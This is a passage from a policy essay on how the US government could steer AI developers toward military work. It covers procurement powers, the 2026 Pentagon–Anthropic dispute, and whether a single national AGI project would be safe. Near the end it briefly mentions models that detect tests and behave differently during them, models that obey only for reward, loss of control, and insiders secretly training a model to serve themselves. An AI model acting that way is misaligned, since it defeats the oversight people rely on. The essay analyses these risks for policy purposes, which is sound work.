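A developer cannot carry out its own plans without chips, even if its contracts and shareholders permit those plans. The allocation power might let the president reserve the necessary chips for a single project. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that experts disagree about whether this would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

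Under American law, a rated order binds Nvidia, the US company that designs most of the leading AI chips, but not the Taiwanese factories that make them. The government could therefore decide which American customer got Nvidia's next shipment more easily than it could make the shipment larger.

Export controls can also change a developer's priorities, by limiting where it can sell. The Commerce Department imposed controls on one of Anthropic's models and lifted them on July 1, 2026. A developer that loses foreign customers because of such controls depends more on domestic ones, including the government. Officials may have good security reasons for the controls, though, and may not be seeking a better bargaining position.

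Electricity and land have become scarce, and the government can offer both. In 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its own sites for private AI data centers. The Atomic Energy Commission built plants for bomb material at two of them, Savannah River and Paducah, in the 1950s. As landlord, the government can use the lease to reserve part of the computing capacity or require security rules that suit classified work. The developer can refuse such terms if it has somewhere else to build.

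The government can also pay for the supplies through loans, subsidies and purchase commitments under another title of the Defense Production Act. In April 2026, Trump used that title to support natural gas supply. The Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion for the Act's programs in fiscal 2027, more than twice the $13.1 billion that the Congressional Research Service could trace since 2020. The largest listed items are for chemicals, minerals and munitions. That much money could build many power plants and data centers if the Pentagon decided AI needed them.

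### Who may know, and who may object

Secrecy affects a developer's priorities by limiting who can argue about them effectively. To make a good case against a military project, a critic has to know what it is for, what it costs and what other work it displaces. If those facts are secret, critics without security clearances are at a disadvantage.

A Pentagon agency handles clearances for most defense contractors' staff, so the customer's own department helps decide which of the developer's employees may see classified work. Clearances normally go only to US citizens, which would exclude many of the best AI researchers. An employee who loses a clearance has little recourse in court. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a clearance and that a federal appeals board could not review the substance of a denial.

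Clearance requirements can change a developer's priorities even if officials don't punish critics. Oppenheimer's loss of clearance in 1954 was an extreme case. More often, a project leader would choose people who were already cleared, and they would tend to have worked for the military before. They might be excellent researchers and still be less likely than their colleagues to ask whether the classified work should come first.

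Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a partial remedy for a government-run project. Technical staff could raise safety concerns through a formal channel that had to resolve them, using a surrogate to keep their names private. She would also protect staff who reasonably believed that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely, whereas an existing federal rule requires a "substantial and specific danger". Her proposal would help people inside the project, though a small team could often guess who had complained. It would do much less for university researchers and journalists, because they could not object to a project they did not know about.

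The government can normally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls. A lab that trains a model with its own money can therefore publish what it likes about the model, subject to export rules, even if the Pentagon uses a copy on a secret network. The lab gives up some of that freedom when it accepts classified data or government funding for the research.

A statute could remove those limits. In 1946, the U.S. Congress restricted all data on nuclear bombs and fissionable material, regardless of who produced it, until the Atomic Energy Commission released it. If a charter treated advanced AI the same way, the developer's staff would need permission to discuss even their civilian work.

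### Appointments and budgets

Shareholders or founders usually choose a private company's directors, and the Pentagon has no say unless it owns shares. At a chartered developer, the president would probably nominate the leaders, and senators would question them before voting on their confirmation. At such a hearing in 1947, Lilienthal promised that weapons would be the Atomic Energy Commission's first duty. A candidate can adopt the military's priorities before taking office, even if no one in the military has asked.

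The power to dismiss a developer's head matters as much. The French government removed Joliot-Curie years before it decided to build a bomb, and a year after the removal it appointed a man who wanted one. If a president could dismiss the head of an AGI developer at will, a defense secretary who lost an argument with the developer could take the dispute to the White House. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to create a board of technical experts that could approve or reject the training of new models. That would protect the developer's research agenda only if board members could keep their seats after disagreeing with the president who appointed them.

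A public budget is another weakness. Under the stopgap law of 2026, agencies generally cannot start projects that were not funded the year before. A chartered developer that relied on yearly appropriations might have to postpone a new training run for months while private labs went ahead with theirs.

Lawmakers can write exceptions, and the customers with the strongest supporters in Congress are likely to get them. One exception in the Congressional Record lets the Energy Department continue three construction projects for nuclear weapons work, including a power upgrade at Los Alamos. Lawmakers also made exceptions for civilian work on weather satellites and the census. But an AGI developer's managers would soon notice if adding a military purpose to a project made it easier to fund.

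### Where a charter weakens the customer

| Channel | Private company | Chartered developer |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Can refuse, unless it has come to depend on the income | May have a legal duty to serve defense agencies, but can have public money for civilian work |
| Rated orders | Must fill them for what it already sells; managers choose who bears the loss | The president may not need them; Congress can decide who bears the loss |
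| Shares | Rights depend on the deal | The state may hold all the votes; Congress can choose which department casts them |
| Chips and sites | Can look for other suppliers | May depend on government sites, but can have a protected supply |
| Secrecy | Can keep privately funded work open | Officials could classify almost everything, unless the charter requires publication |
| Appointments and budgets | Mostly closed to the customer | Open to it through the president and Congress |

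A charter would help most with dividing scarce compute. A private lab's managers can choose any row of the 100-unit table without telling anyone. Congress could write a rule for dividing compute into the charter, and the developer could then show a military customer that the law did not allow it to take all the lost compute from safety work. The charter would have to mention the Defense Production Act explicitly, because otherwise government lawyers could argue that the Act's priorities came first.

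A developer with its own civilian appropriation for medicine, science and safety would not need military income to keep its staff. The Atomic Energy Commission had its own appropriation, but it spent most of it on weapons, and the armed forces did not have to pay for the bombs they requested. A charter that made military customers pay the full cost of their compute would at least give them a reason to ask for less.

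A private company is better placed than a chartered developer to refuse work and limit secrecy. It can turn down a contract, sue the government and keep its main models out of classified work. If a chartered developer belonged to the executive branch, the president could probably direct much of its work without issuing a rated order, and its managers could not easily sue the government. Unless Congress wrote limits into the charter, those managers would have less legal protection from a military customer than Anthropic had in February 2026.

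## What did the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic show about refusing military terms?

On February 26, 2026, Anthropic publicly refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for two purposes. The next day, the government tried to cut the company off from every federal agency and defense contractor. Most of the facts come from two rulings. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sided mainly with Anthropic in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, sided with the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

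### Anthropic's earlier military work

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, Anthropic's set of models for national-security users. The company also got a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models were the first on classified military networks.

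By January 2026 Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. They prohibited only mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could choose a target and launch a strike on its own. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits, because it could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it.

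### "Any lawful use"

In the fall of 2025 the two sides began discussing whether to add Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI portal. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions.

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy by including the "any lawful use" rule for AI contracts in his AI strategy memorandum. The rule was in a section where he promised "Hard-Nosed Realism" instead of "Utopian Idealism". After that, a supplier that wanted an exception had to ask officials to break the secretary's rule.

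Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the company's refusal on grounds of reliability and rights. He wrote that some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". The company also argued that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible" in surveillance, in ways that existing law had not anticipated. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

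The Pentagon's argument was about who should make military policy. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the military's rules could not be "in the hands of one private company".

Michael's best evidence was a December 4, 2025 meeting at which, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to either prohibition. A commander under attack could reasonably object to that. But the Pentagon would not have needed to call about the many uses the contract already allowed, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions.

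### The threats and the designation

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". He threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk if it refused, or possibly to invoke the Defense Production Act instead. Lin later pointed out that threatening to invoke the Act implied Anthropic was essential to national security, while threatening the supply-chain designation implied the company endangered it.

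Amodei replied on February 26 that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He also barred every company that did business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", even activity unrelated to defense.

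The formal reasons came afterwards. Michael finished a four-page memorandum on March 2, and Hegseth signed the designation on March 3. On March 4 Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." He was still trying to buy Anthropic's models, so it is hard to believe he thought the company might sabotage them.

### Two laws, two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws.

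| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 defense procurement provision | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Request to suspend the government's actions | Granted on March 26 | Refused on April 8 |
| Decision | August 27, mainly for Anthropic | September 25, for the Pentagon by two votes to one |

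Lin held that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand, and misused the 2010 law. By then the government had largely dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude on military systems, and had conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Its remaining argument was that officials did not trust the company, and they had cited the company's statements to the press as a reason. Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

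In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objected on behalf of a think tank that supports the administration's position. He thought Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

The appeals court in Washington took a similar view a month later. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. A dispute over Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether it would perform as needed. They ruled that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term and not for its views on regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

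The incidents look less serious in Lin's account. The refused tasks she describes came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. An unnamed Anthropic executive had raised a question with a military software supplier, which was apparently the overseas dispute. Amodei then told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use. Lin's account of the facts is probably more accurate, but Katsas and Rao applied a law with a broader definition of risk and gave the Pentagon more benefit of the doubt.

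The judges' reasoning could affect other companies too. All the leading developers train their models to refuse some requests, so the Pentagon could treat ordinary safeguards as a supply-chain risk. The technology trade group CCIA warned in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that this creates uncertainty for contractors. Frazier argued in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) that the judges had relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

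On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (petition quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had apparently not decided on the request by November 20, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch.

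At the start of December 2026, the Pentagon could apparently still bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for the department. Lin ruled against the wider ban, which covered civilian agencies and contractors' unrelated business.

### What OpenAI and Google accepted

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic. Altman said it prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force, which sounds close to what Anthropic had wanted. But Hegseth's memorandum already required "any lawful use" wording in such contracts, so OpenAI presumably accepted that wording. The agreement could contain both if OpenAI's prohibitions mostly repeat existing law and Pentagon policy. In that case, they would protect the public only as long as the law and policy stayed the same.

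In a staff memo that the news site The Information published, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". OpenAI had just taken business from Anthropic, so his opinion is weak evidence about the contract.

Google reached a classified agreement in April 2026. Toh and Mullins write that the deals with Anthropic's rivals appear to give the Pentagon more control over how it uses their models in military operations. Even written limits may not restrain the Pentagon much. If OpenAI and Google can see no more of its classified work than Anthropic could, they will not know when it breaks those limits.

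OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil on August 31, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*. The dispute had begun over this portal, which now offered three of Claude's competitors.

### How hard was Claude to replace?

Hegseth told Amodei in February that the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from". On March 5, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days, until September 1, to remove Anthropic's products. Stone (2026) reported in *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* that by April, generals were calling small AI companies that had rarely received such attention.

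The Pentagon missed its deadline by about a month. On September 11 it was still moving classified work to other models, according to Vincent. *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a BBC article in Prensa Libre, reported in early October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, a little over seven months after Hegseth's announcement. 정 attributed the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude.

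Toh and Mullins doubted in late October that the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. However, the reports they cite on the difficulty of removing Claude date from March, when the removal had barely begun. The government's interest in Anthropic's next model, Mythos, is better evidence that the company still had something others lacked. In April, while the Pentagon was removing Claude, news outlets reported that the NSA, a Pentagon agency, was starting to use Mythos.

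The Pentagon could therefore replace Claude within a year, though nobody outside it knows whether the new models do the work as well. Seven months is a long time during a war, so Anthropic had some bargaining power in February. That power shrank each time the Pentagon moved a system to another supplier.

### Leverage without redirection

The dispute was about what the Pentagon could do with Claude. Hegseth did not ask Anthropic to move researchers to military projects, reserve compute for the armed forces or design its next model to meet a military requirement. Anthropic had built Claude Gov for national-security users before the dispute began, and its main business was still selling to commercial customers. The case is not evidence of redirection when judged by budget, compute and research agenda.

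The dispute is evidence that the government had more leverage over Anthropic than the size of the Pentagon's contract suggests. The contract, signed in July 2025, ran for two years and was worth at most about $100 million a year. Anthropic estimated that the full ban would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be 20 times the contract's yearly value. Anthropic had an obvious reason to estimate high, but Lin noted that the government had not rebutted the estimate.

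Most of that loss would have come through other companies. Many large businesses sell something to the Pentagon, and Hegseth had told all of them to choose between Anthropic and the military. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm. Lin found that the 2010 law gave Hegseth no power to impose such a boycott, but customers can leave long before a judge rules. A developer can therefore be vulnerable to a national-security customer that provides only a small part of its income.

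The appeals court's reasoning bears most directly on what a lab works on, because the court counted restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude as part of the risk. Anthropic develops these restrictions as safety work, and they include refusing to help make biological and nuclear weapons. If a company can lose military customers over its safeguards, its managers have a reason to spend less on them, or at least to build military versions without them. Anthropic's rivals may already face this pressure, but no public evidence so far shows that any of them has changed its research because of it.

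### What would a chartered developer keep?

Anthropic resisted with help from the courts, its other customers, the public and people in the industry. A chartered developer would get less help from each of them.

The courts helped Anthropic most. A court in California suspended the ban 17 days after Anthropic sued, largely because the Constitution protects a private company that criticizes the government. A chartered developer might not have that protection. In 1995 the Supreme Court held that Amtrak, the passenger railroad, was part of the government for First Amendment purposes, because Congress had created it to serve public goals and the government appointed most of its directors. A developer set up the same way would probably have to respect other people's free speech but have little protection for its own. It could still argue that an order violated its charter, if Congress had given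 it the right to sue.

**Other customers** kept Anthropic in business. A chartered developer might sell mainly to health, energy and science agencies, but civilian agencies are not independent customers when a president takes the Pentagon's side. Lin found that eight agencies besides the Pentagon, including the Treasury and the State Department, had issued orders to drop Anthropic, most of them within hours of Trump's post. The Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency sent stop-work orders. Private and foreign buyers would give a chartered developer more protection, if its charter allowed it to serve them.

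**Public support** is harder to measure. Retired officers, 149 former judges, civil liberties groups and Catholic theologians all filed briefs for Anthropic in Washington, and only Thayer filed one for the Pentagon. These briefs show which organized groups cared enough to act, but they don't measure what most voters thought. They also did not win the case, and Lin found that Anthropic's public statements were a large part of why the government punished it.

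The head of a chartered developer could appeal to the public too and, unlike Anthropic, could cite a charter. But a president might be able to dismiss that person immediately. Lin also noted that the government may restrict its employees' speech in ways it could not restrict the public's.

**Staff** can refuse to do the work, complain in public or leave. In 2018 Google withdrew from Project Maven, the program that produced the Pentagon's targeting platform, after thousands of employees protested. In 2026 employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, though their own employers were selling to the Pentagon. A chartered developer's researchers could still resign, and the best would be hard to replace. The threat of resignation would be weaker if a national project had absorbed all the leading laboratories, because researchers would have nowhere else to do the same work.

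### Did willing rivals make refusal ineffective?

Anthropic's refusal probably did little to keep AI out of the two uses. The Pentagon bought from companies that accepted its terms, and any limits those companies kept appear to be looser. The protest at Google had a similar result. Palantir took over the work, and Maven became a central military system. One company's refusal can delay the military by some months and change who supplies it.

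The refusal kept Anthropic out of work it considered unsafe and made the terms of military AI contracts a public issue. It may also have helped OpenAI get whatever limits it got, because the Pentagon had a reason to show that a reasonable company could reach a deal. This is a guess, and OpenAI might have asked for the same terms anyway.

Anthropic's rivals made its refusal ineffective, but they also made it easier for the company to survive. Hegseth could carry out his threat to drop Claude because he could buy other models. Without them, he would have had a much stronger reason to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to serve the military. A chartered developer that was the country's only source of AGI would face that greater risk of compulsion from the start.

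## Would giving military work priority be justified, and would it be safe?

In the dispute over Claude, the Pentagon argued mainly about who had the right to decide, while Anthropic argued partly about what its model could safely do. Both could be right, because a government can have the right to put military work first and still do it dangerously. A company that refuses such work can make people safer even if it has no right to set military policy.

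### An elected government's claim

Voters expect their government to defend them, and nobody else can do it. An elected government may build warships before hospitals if it judges the danger serious enough, and it seems entitled to rank the uses of AI in the same way. The directors of an AI company may be wiser than the defense secretary, but they answer to shareholders or serve a founder's aims, and voters did not choose them and cannot remove them.

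The Pentagon's Emil Michael used this argument when he called Anthropic's position "undemocratic", according to Lawfare. He argued that Congress writes the laws, the president signs them, agencies obey them, and no company should add policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed". Small Wars Journal similarly complained that a founder's conscience could end up setting the rules of war.

A week before the ban, Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, accepted much of this. He agreed that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the Pentagon an F-35 and then tell it which missions to fly. But he thought a company could refuse to sell, as long as it accepted losing the business. He also asked readers who sympathized with Anthropic to imagine a president in 2029 whose AI supplier refused to help with asylum applications or civil rights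 enforcement. He thought that president should be able to drop the supplier, but a principle that gives companies the last word would protect the supplier as well as Anthropic.

The case for elected government is sound but limited, and it supports the Pentagon less than Michael suggested. He appealed to what Congress had passed, but Rozenshtein found only some reporting requirements and no substantive rules about which military uses of AI are acceptable. DefenseScoop (2026) described a policy that rested largely on the Pentagon's own guidance, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment". By February 27, the day of the ban, Congress seemed to have contributed only a letter from four senators asking both sides to keep talking, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Members of Congress proposed new laws later in the year, which Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age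 of Military AI* (2026) reviewed.

An official who invokes Congress when Congress has not decided is defending the executive's own choice. That choice has some democratic authority because voters elect the president, but it has less than a statute, which requires a public vote by many elected legislators and also binds the next president. Older laws do not settle the question because, as Anthropic had argued about surveillance, the legislators who wrote them did not anticipate what AI can do.

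Secrecy weakens the claim further, because voters cannot approve or punish a priority they do not know about. They can know the priority without knowing everything. In 1947 Americans could learn that weapons came first, because Lilienthal had said so at a public hearing, even though the number of atomic bombs was secret. The debate over the hydrogen bomb two years later took place in secret. An AGI developer could be as open as the government was in 1947 by publishing the share of its compute that went to military work while keeping the work itself classified. Briefing a few legislators in private is a weaker substitute. The leaders of the Joint Committee knew many of the Atomic Energy Commission's secrets, and they mostly pressed for more weapons.

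For a chartered developer, the argument from democratic authority can support putting civilian work first. If Congress has named science, public welfare and safe development as the mission, a defense secretary who puts military work first is overriding elected legislators. The developer's managers would be defending a public decision rather than their own consciences, which makes their position stronger than Anthropic's was. If Congress ranks defense first, as it did in 1946, the same argument supports the military. Either way, someone who wants to change the priorities should ask Congress to amend the charter. A sudden attack might justify changing them before Congress can vote, but not keeping the change in place for years.

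Even a fully open vote in Congress would leave out most of the people at risk. A war or an AI system that escaped human control would also harm people in other countries, who have no say in American elections. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* predicts that its proposed alliance would be more legitimate than a purely national project or one run by large technology companies, but the alliance would still exclude most of the world, including China.

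### If a rival got there first

Some advocates of military priority argue more from necessity than from rights. An opinion piece on Fox News argued that China ties AI development directly to the state, that no executives in Beijing refuse the military, and that competition does not stop while Americans argue about contracts. It also called for Congress to restrict mass surveillance of Americans, so even someone convinced that the US is in a race with China may not want the military to get everything it asks for.

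*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines this argument by accepting its assumptions that the first country with superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and want above all to survive. The advantage could be decisive only if the technology improved too quickly for other countries to catch up and could overcome their nuclear weapons. But people are most likely to lose control of the technology when it improves that quickly, and a system able to defeat China's armed forces could presumably defeat America's. The paper concludes that anyone who accepts the case for racing should be terrified of doing it.

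A calculation with invented numbers shows what this depends on. Suppose a country values mutual restraint at 1 and a catastrophic war or loss of control at 0. Being first with a superintelligence that stays under control is worth $V = 1.5$, and living under a rival's lead is worth $L$. The winner has a 60 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe if it can take its time, but only a 30 percent chance if two countries are racing.

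If the rival holds back, racing alone is worth $0.6 \times 1.5 = 0.9$. That is less than 1, so the country should hold back too. If the rival races, holding back is worth $0.6L$. Joining the race, with an even chance of winning, is worth

$$0.3\,(0.5 \times 1.5 + 0.5L) = 0.225 + 0.15L,$$

which is more than $0.6L$ whenever $L$ is below 0.5.

A government that thinks a rival's victory would be less than half as good as mutual restraint should therefore race if it expects its rival to race and hold back otherwise. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. With these numbers, $V$ would have to exceed about 1.67 for the trust dilemma to become a prisoner's dilemma.

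*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker result because it assumes that the country that comes second has no chance of control, so even a slim chance looks better than none. The paper calls the conditions under which competitors deploy as fast as they can, even though they expect doing so to leave them worse off, the "suicide region."

Coming second in an AI race may not be that bad. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite analysts who think spies would soon erase any lead, and the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. They add that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

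A rival's lead is also a better argument for speeding up development than for prioritizing military work. If being first with AGI matters most, the developer should use its chips to train the next model, and letting the army use a fifth of them to run the current model would slow that training. Katzke and Futerman note that a country might gain more by spreading AGI through its economy than by leading in its development. In that case, using AGI in hospitals and factories could strengthen the country as much as using it in Pentagon projects.

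### What a single project would do for safety

Most of the claimed safety benefits of a government-run project come from having one developer, whoever its main customer is. Barnett and Scher rated four possible futures on four dangers, including "lock-in", in which a bad state of affairs, such as a global dictatorship, becomes permanent. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to be able to halt advanced AI development everywhere.

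| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International ability to halt AI, then a halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project racing for dominance | High | Low | High | High |
| Private companies, little regulation | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Countries deter each other by threatening sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

These ratings are judgments, not measurements. The national project is rated better than private development on misuse, worse on war and lock-in, and no better on loss of control. The scenario assumes the project has a military aim, so the ratings do not show how a civilian national project would score.

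The low rating for misuse depends largely on protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. If the government guarded the weights as closely as Aschenbrenner proposed, terrorists would find it harder to steal a model that could help them make a biological weapon. A rival government would also find it harder to catch up by theft, so the developer would have less reason to hurry.

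The evidence that companies need help with security is fairly good. The research organization RAND defines five levels of security. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* judged in September 2024 that no AI company had reached the third level, which would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees but not the most capable states. That judgment is now two years old. Hastings-Woodhouse cites RAND's finding that keeping model weights from determined states may be impossible without government assistance.

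But Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, sees no reason in principle why the government couldn't assist several companies (*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, 2024). A single project would also attract earlier and more serious attacks, and a very large one might have more people and buildings to protect than several smaller ones. Forethought therefore expects centralization to protect better against ordinary thieves than against China.

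Giving military work priority could make the model more secure or less secure. Defense agencies are used to guarding secrets, but an army that wants the best model at bases and headquarters around the world needs copies of it there, or at least connections to it, and each copy or connection is another place to attack.

Merging the labs would also leave fewer developers racing each other. A merged lab with no domestic competitor could plausibly delay a release without losing customers, which would give testers more time. But Forethought points out that competitors also examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. Regulation could slow several companies down without merging them.

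The effect on competition with China is harder to predict. Combining the country's chips might give the United States the larger lead that Aschenbrenner wanted to use partly for safety, but China might respond by combining its own. Even with a larger lead, politicians who had created a project to beat China might find it hard to pause the work. This would be less of a problem for a project with a civilian purpose.

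The third benefit is the power to halt development, since one cautious lab among several cannot make its competitors wait. Barnett and Scher accept that a halt would be easier to organize with fewer developers, and that a national project whose leaders recognized the danger could turn to building the means of enforcing one. But an incautious leader of a single project could also refuse to halt and overrule every cautious scientist, much as Truman approved the hydrogen bomb against the advice of most of his atomic energy commissioners.

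### What putting the military first would add

Military priority could tie the developer's deadlines to a rival's expected progress. If intelligence officers reported that China would have a certain ability within a year, the armed forces might ask for it sooner, and managers might cut whatever did not help them meet the date. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rivalry makes governments willing to accept a greater risk of losing control of AI. Barnett and Scher think hurrying is especially bad because people need time to notice problems as well as solve them.

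Private labs hurry too, which is why Barnett and Scher rate both futures "high" on loss of control. But a military deadline is probably harder to move than a commercial one, because an officer may believe that coming second means losing a war, not just money. Companies also have to worry about lawsuits. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that well-designed private liability can deter unsafe deployment, and a government project would probably face less liability.

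A second concern is that the military might want models trained to break into networks, deceive an enemy and work for long periods without instructions. Those skills would also help a model that had escaped human control, or a thief who had stolen one. Hendrycks and colleagues make the related point that armed forces want some of the most hazardous capabilities.

Civilian work produces some of the same skills as military work, since a model that can repair software flaws can usually find them. Military priority would have more effect on how far the developer takes such training and what it connects the model to. Rendall and colleagues discuss the worst case, in which governments let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Several nuclear states have given assurances that they won't, but the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating part of that decision, and a weaker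 state that was falling behind might be tempted to let AI make it.

A narrow military requirement could be safer than an ambitious civilian one. Barnett and Scher suggest that a project aiming at one specific strategic capability might need less intelligent AI than one that builds superintelligence first and looks for uses afterwards. Better missile defense software, for example, might not require a system that could outwit its developers. This helps only if the military asks for something narrow, but in 2024 the U.S.-China commission recommended acquiring AGI itself.

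Secrecy also makes mistakes last longer, because fewer people can look for them. Any merger of the labs would remove competitors with the skill and motive to expose each other's failures, and military priority would probably exclude university researchers and journalists. Outsiders could spot the possible trapdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG only because the method was public. Rendall and colleagues note that leading AI models can often detect tests and sometimes behave differently during them. AI may therefore need outside testers more than encryption does, since a small cleared team would have fewer ideas for catching this behavior.

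Finally, the developer might come to equate safety with reliability for the user. A commander mainly wants a system that works under fire and follows orders, so testers would measure those qualities and managers would report the results as safety. The armed forces have good reason to want reliability, because a weapon that ignores orders endangers its own side. Military money could also pay for better ways of controlling AI.

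But a system can pass every reliability test and still be dangerous to everybody else, such as by helping an authorized user plan something terrible. Reliability tests may also fail to show why a system obeys, which is a deeper problem. Rendall and colleagues explain that training rewards a model's behavior, and that many different goals could produce the same behavior. A model that shares its developers' aims may look identical to one that obeys because it expects a reward, until circumstances change.

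No public evidence yet shows that any developer has redefined safety in this way, though the appeals court's ruling against Anthropic gives companies a reason to do so.

### How other states might respond

Hendrycks and colleagues expect other governments to react to an American bid for dominance before it succeeds. A rival that believed its survival was at stake would try to sabotage the project, perhaps first with cyberattacks on data centers and, if those failed, with strikes on the data centers or their power supply. The United States might retaliate, and the two countries could end up at war. But the threat of sabotage could keep the peace if it led each side to hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues call this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the "mutual assured destruction" of the Cold War.

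Critics accept that there is cause for alarm but doubt that the threat of sabotage would work as a deterrent. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, points out that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, while AI development has no clear line that would trigger a response. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that sabotage helps only if rivals can watch AI progress and interrupt it in time. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied that no capable state would stay passive while a rival gained an insurmountable lead, and that the right stabilizing measures could make the threat of sabotage useful.

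Better security could make a conflict more violent. Barnett and Scher note that MAIM needs a developer secure enough to keep out terrorists but open enough for rival governments to observe and sabotage it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) says that if a project became nearly immune to hacking, its rivals could threaten it only with missiles. So protecting model weights, the best safety argument for a government project, could remove the less violent ways of stopping it.

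These arguments all rest on reasoning and historical analogy. Rendall and colleagues take the danger of war seriously, but they also give reasons to doubt that a rival would attack. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and the authors find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. They think the danger would rise sharply if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very rapidly, or if the competition worsened a crisis over Taiwan and its chip factories.

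Military priority probably matters most here. A rival would find it harder to believe that a developer was working on medicines and better software if generals set the requirements. Even a civilian charter would not fully reassure rivals, because a government could quickly turn a general model to military use. China might also centralize its own development in response to any American merger. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful, because they think inspectors could distinguish a superintelligence project from ordinary civilian AI. The size of the data centers might help, though it would not reveal what a training run was for.

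### Power in a few hands

Forethought's main objection to a single project is that it would give too much power to too few people. The project would have no Western competitor, so it could keep its best systems to itself and leave everyone else with worse AI. It would also be closer to the government than any one of several companies could be, because the president can pay much more attention to one project than to five.

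The most extreme danger is a coup by a few people inside the project, who might secretly train a model to serve them personally. Without rival labs, fewer experts would be able to discover this. Forethought considers a coup more likely with a single project than with several.

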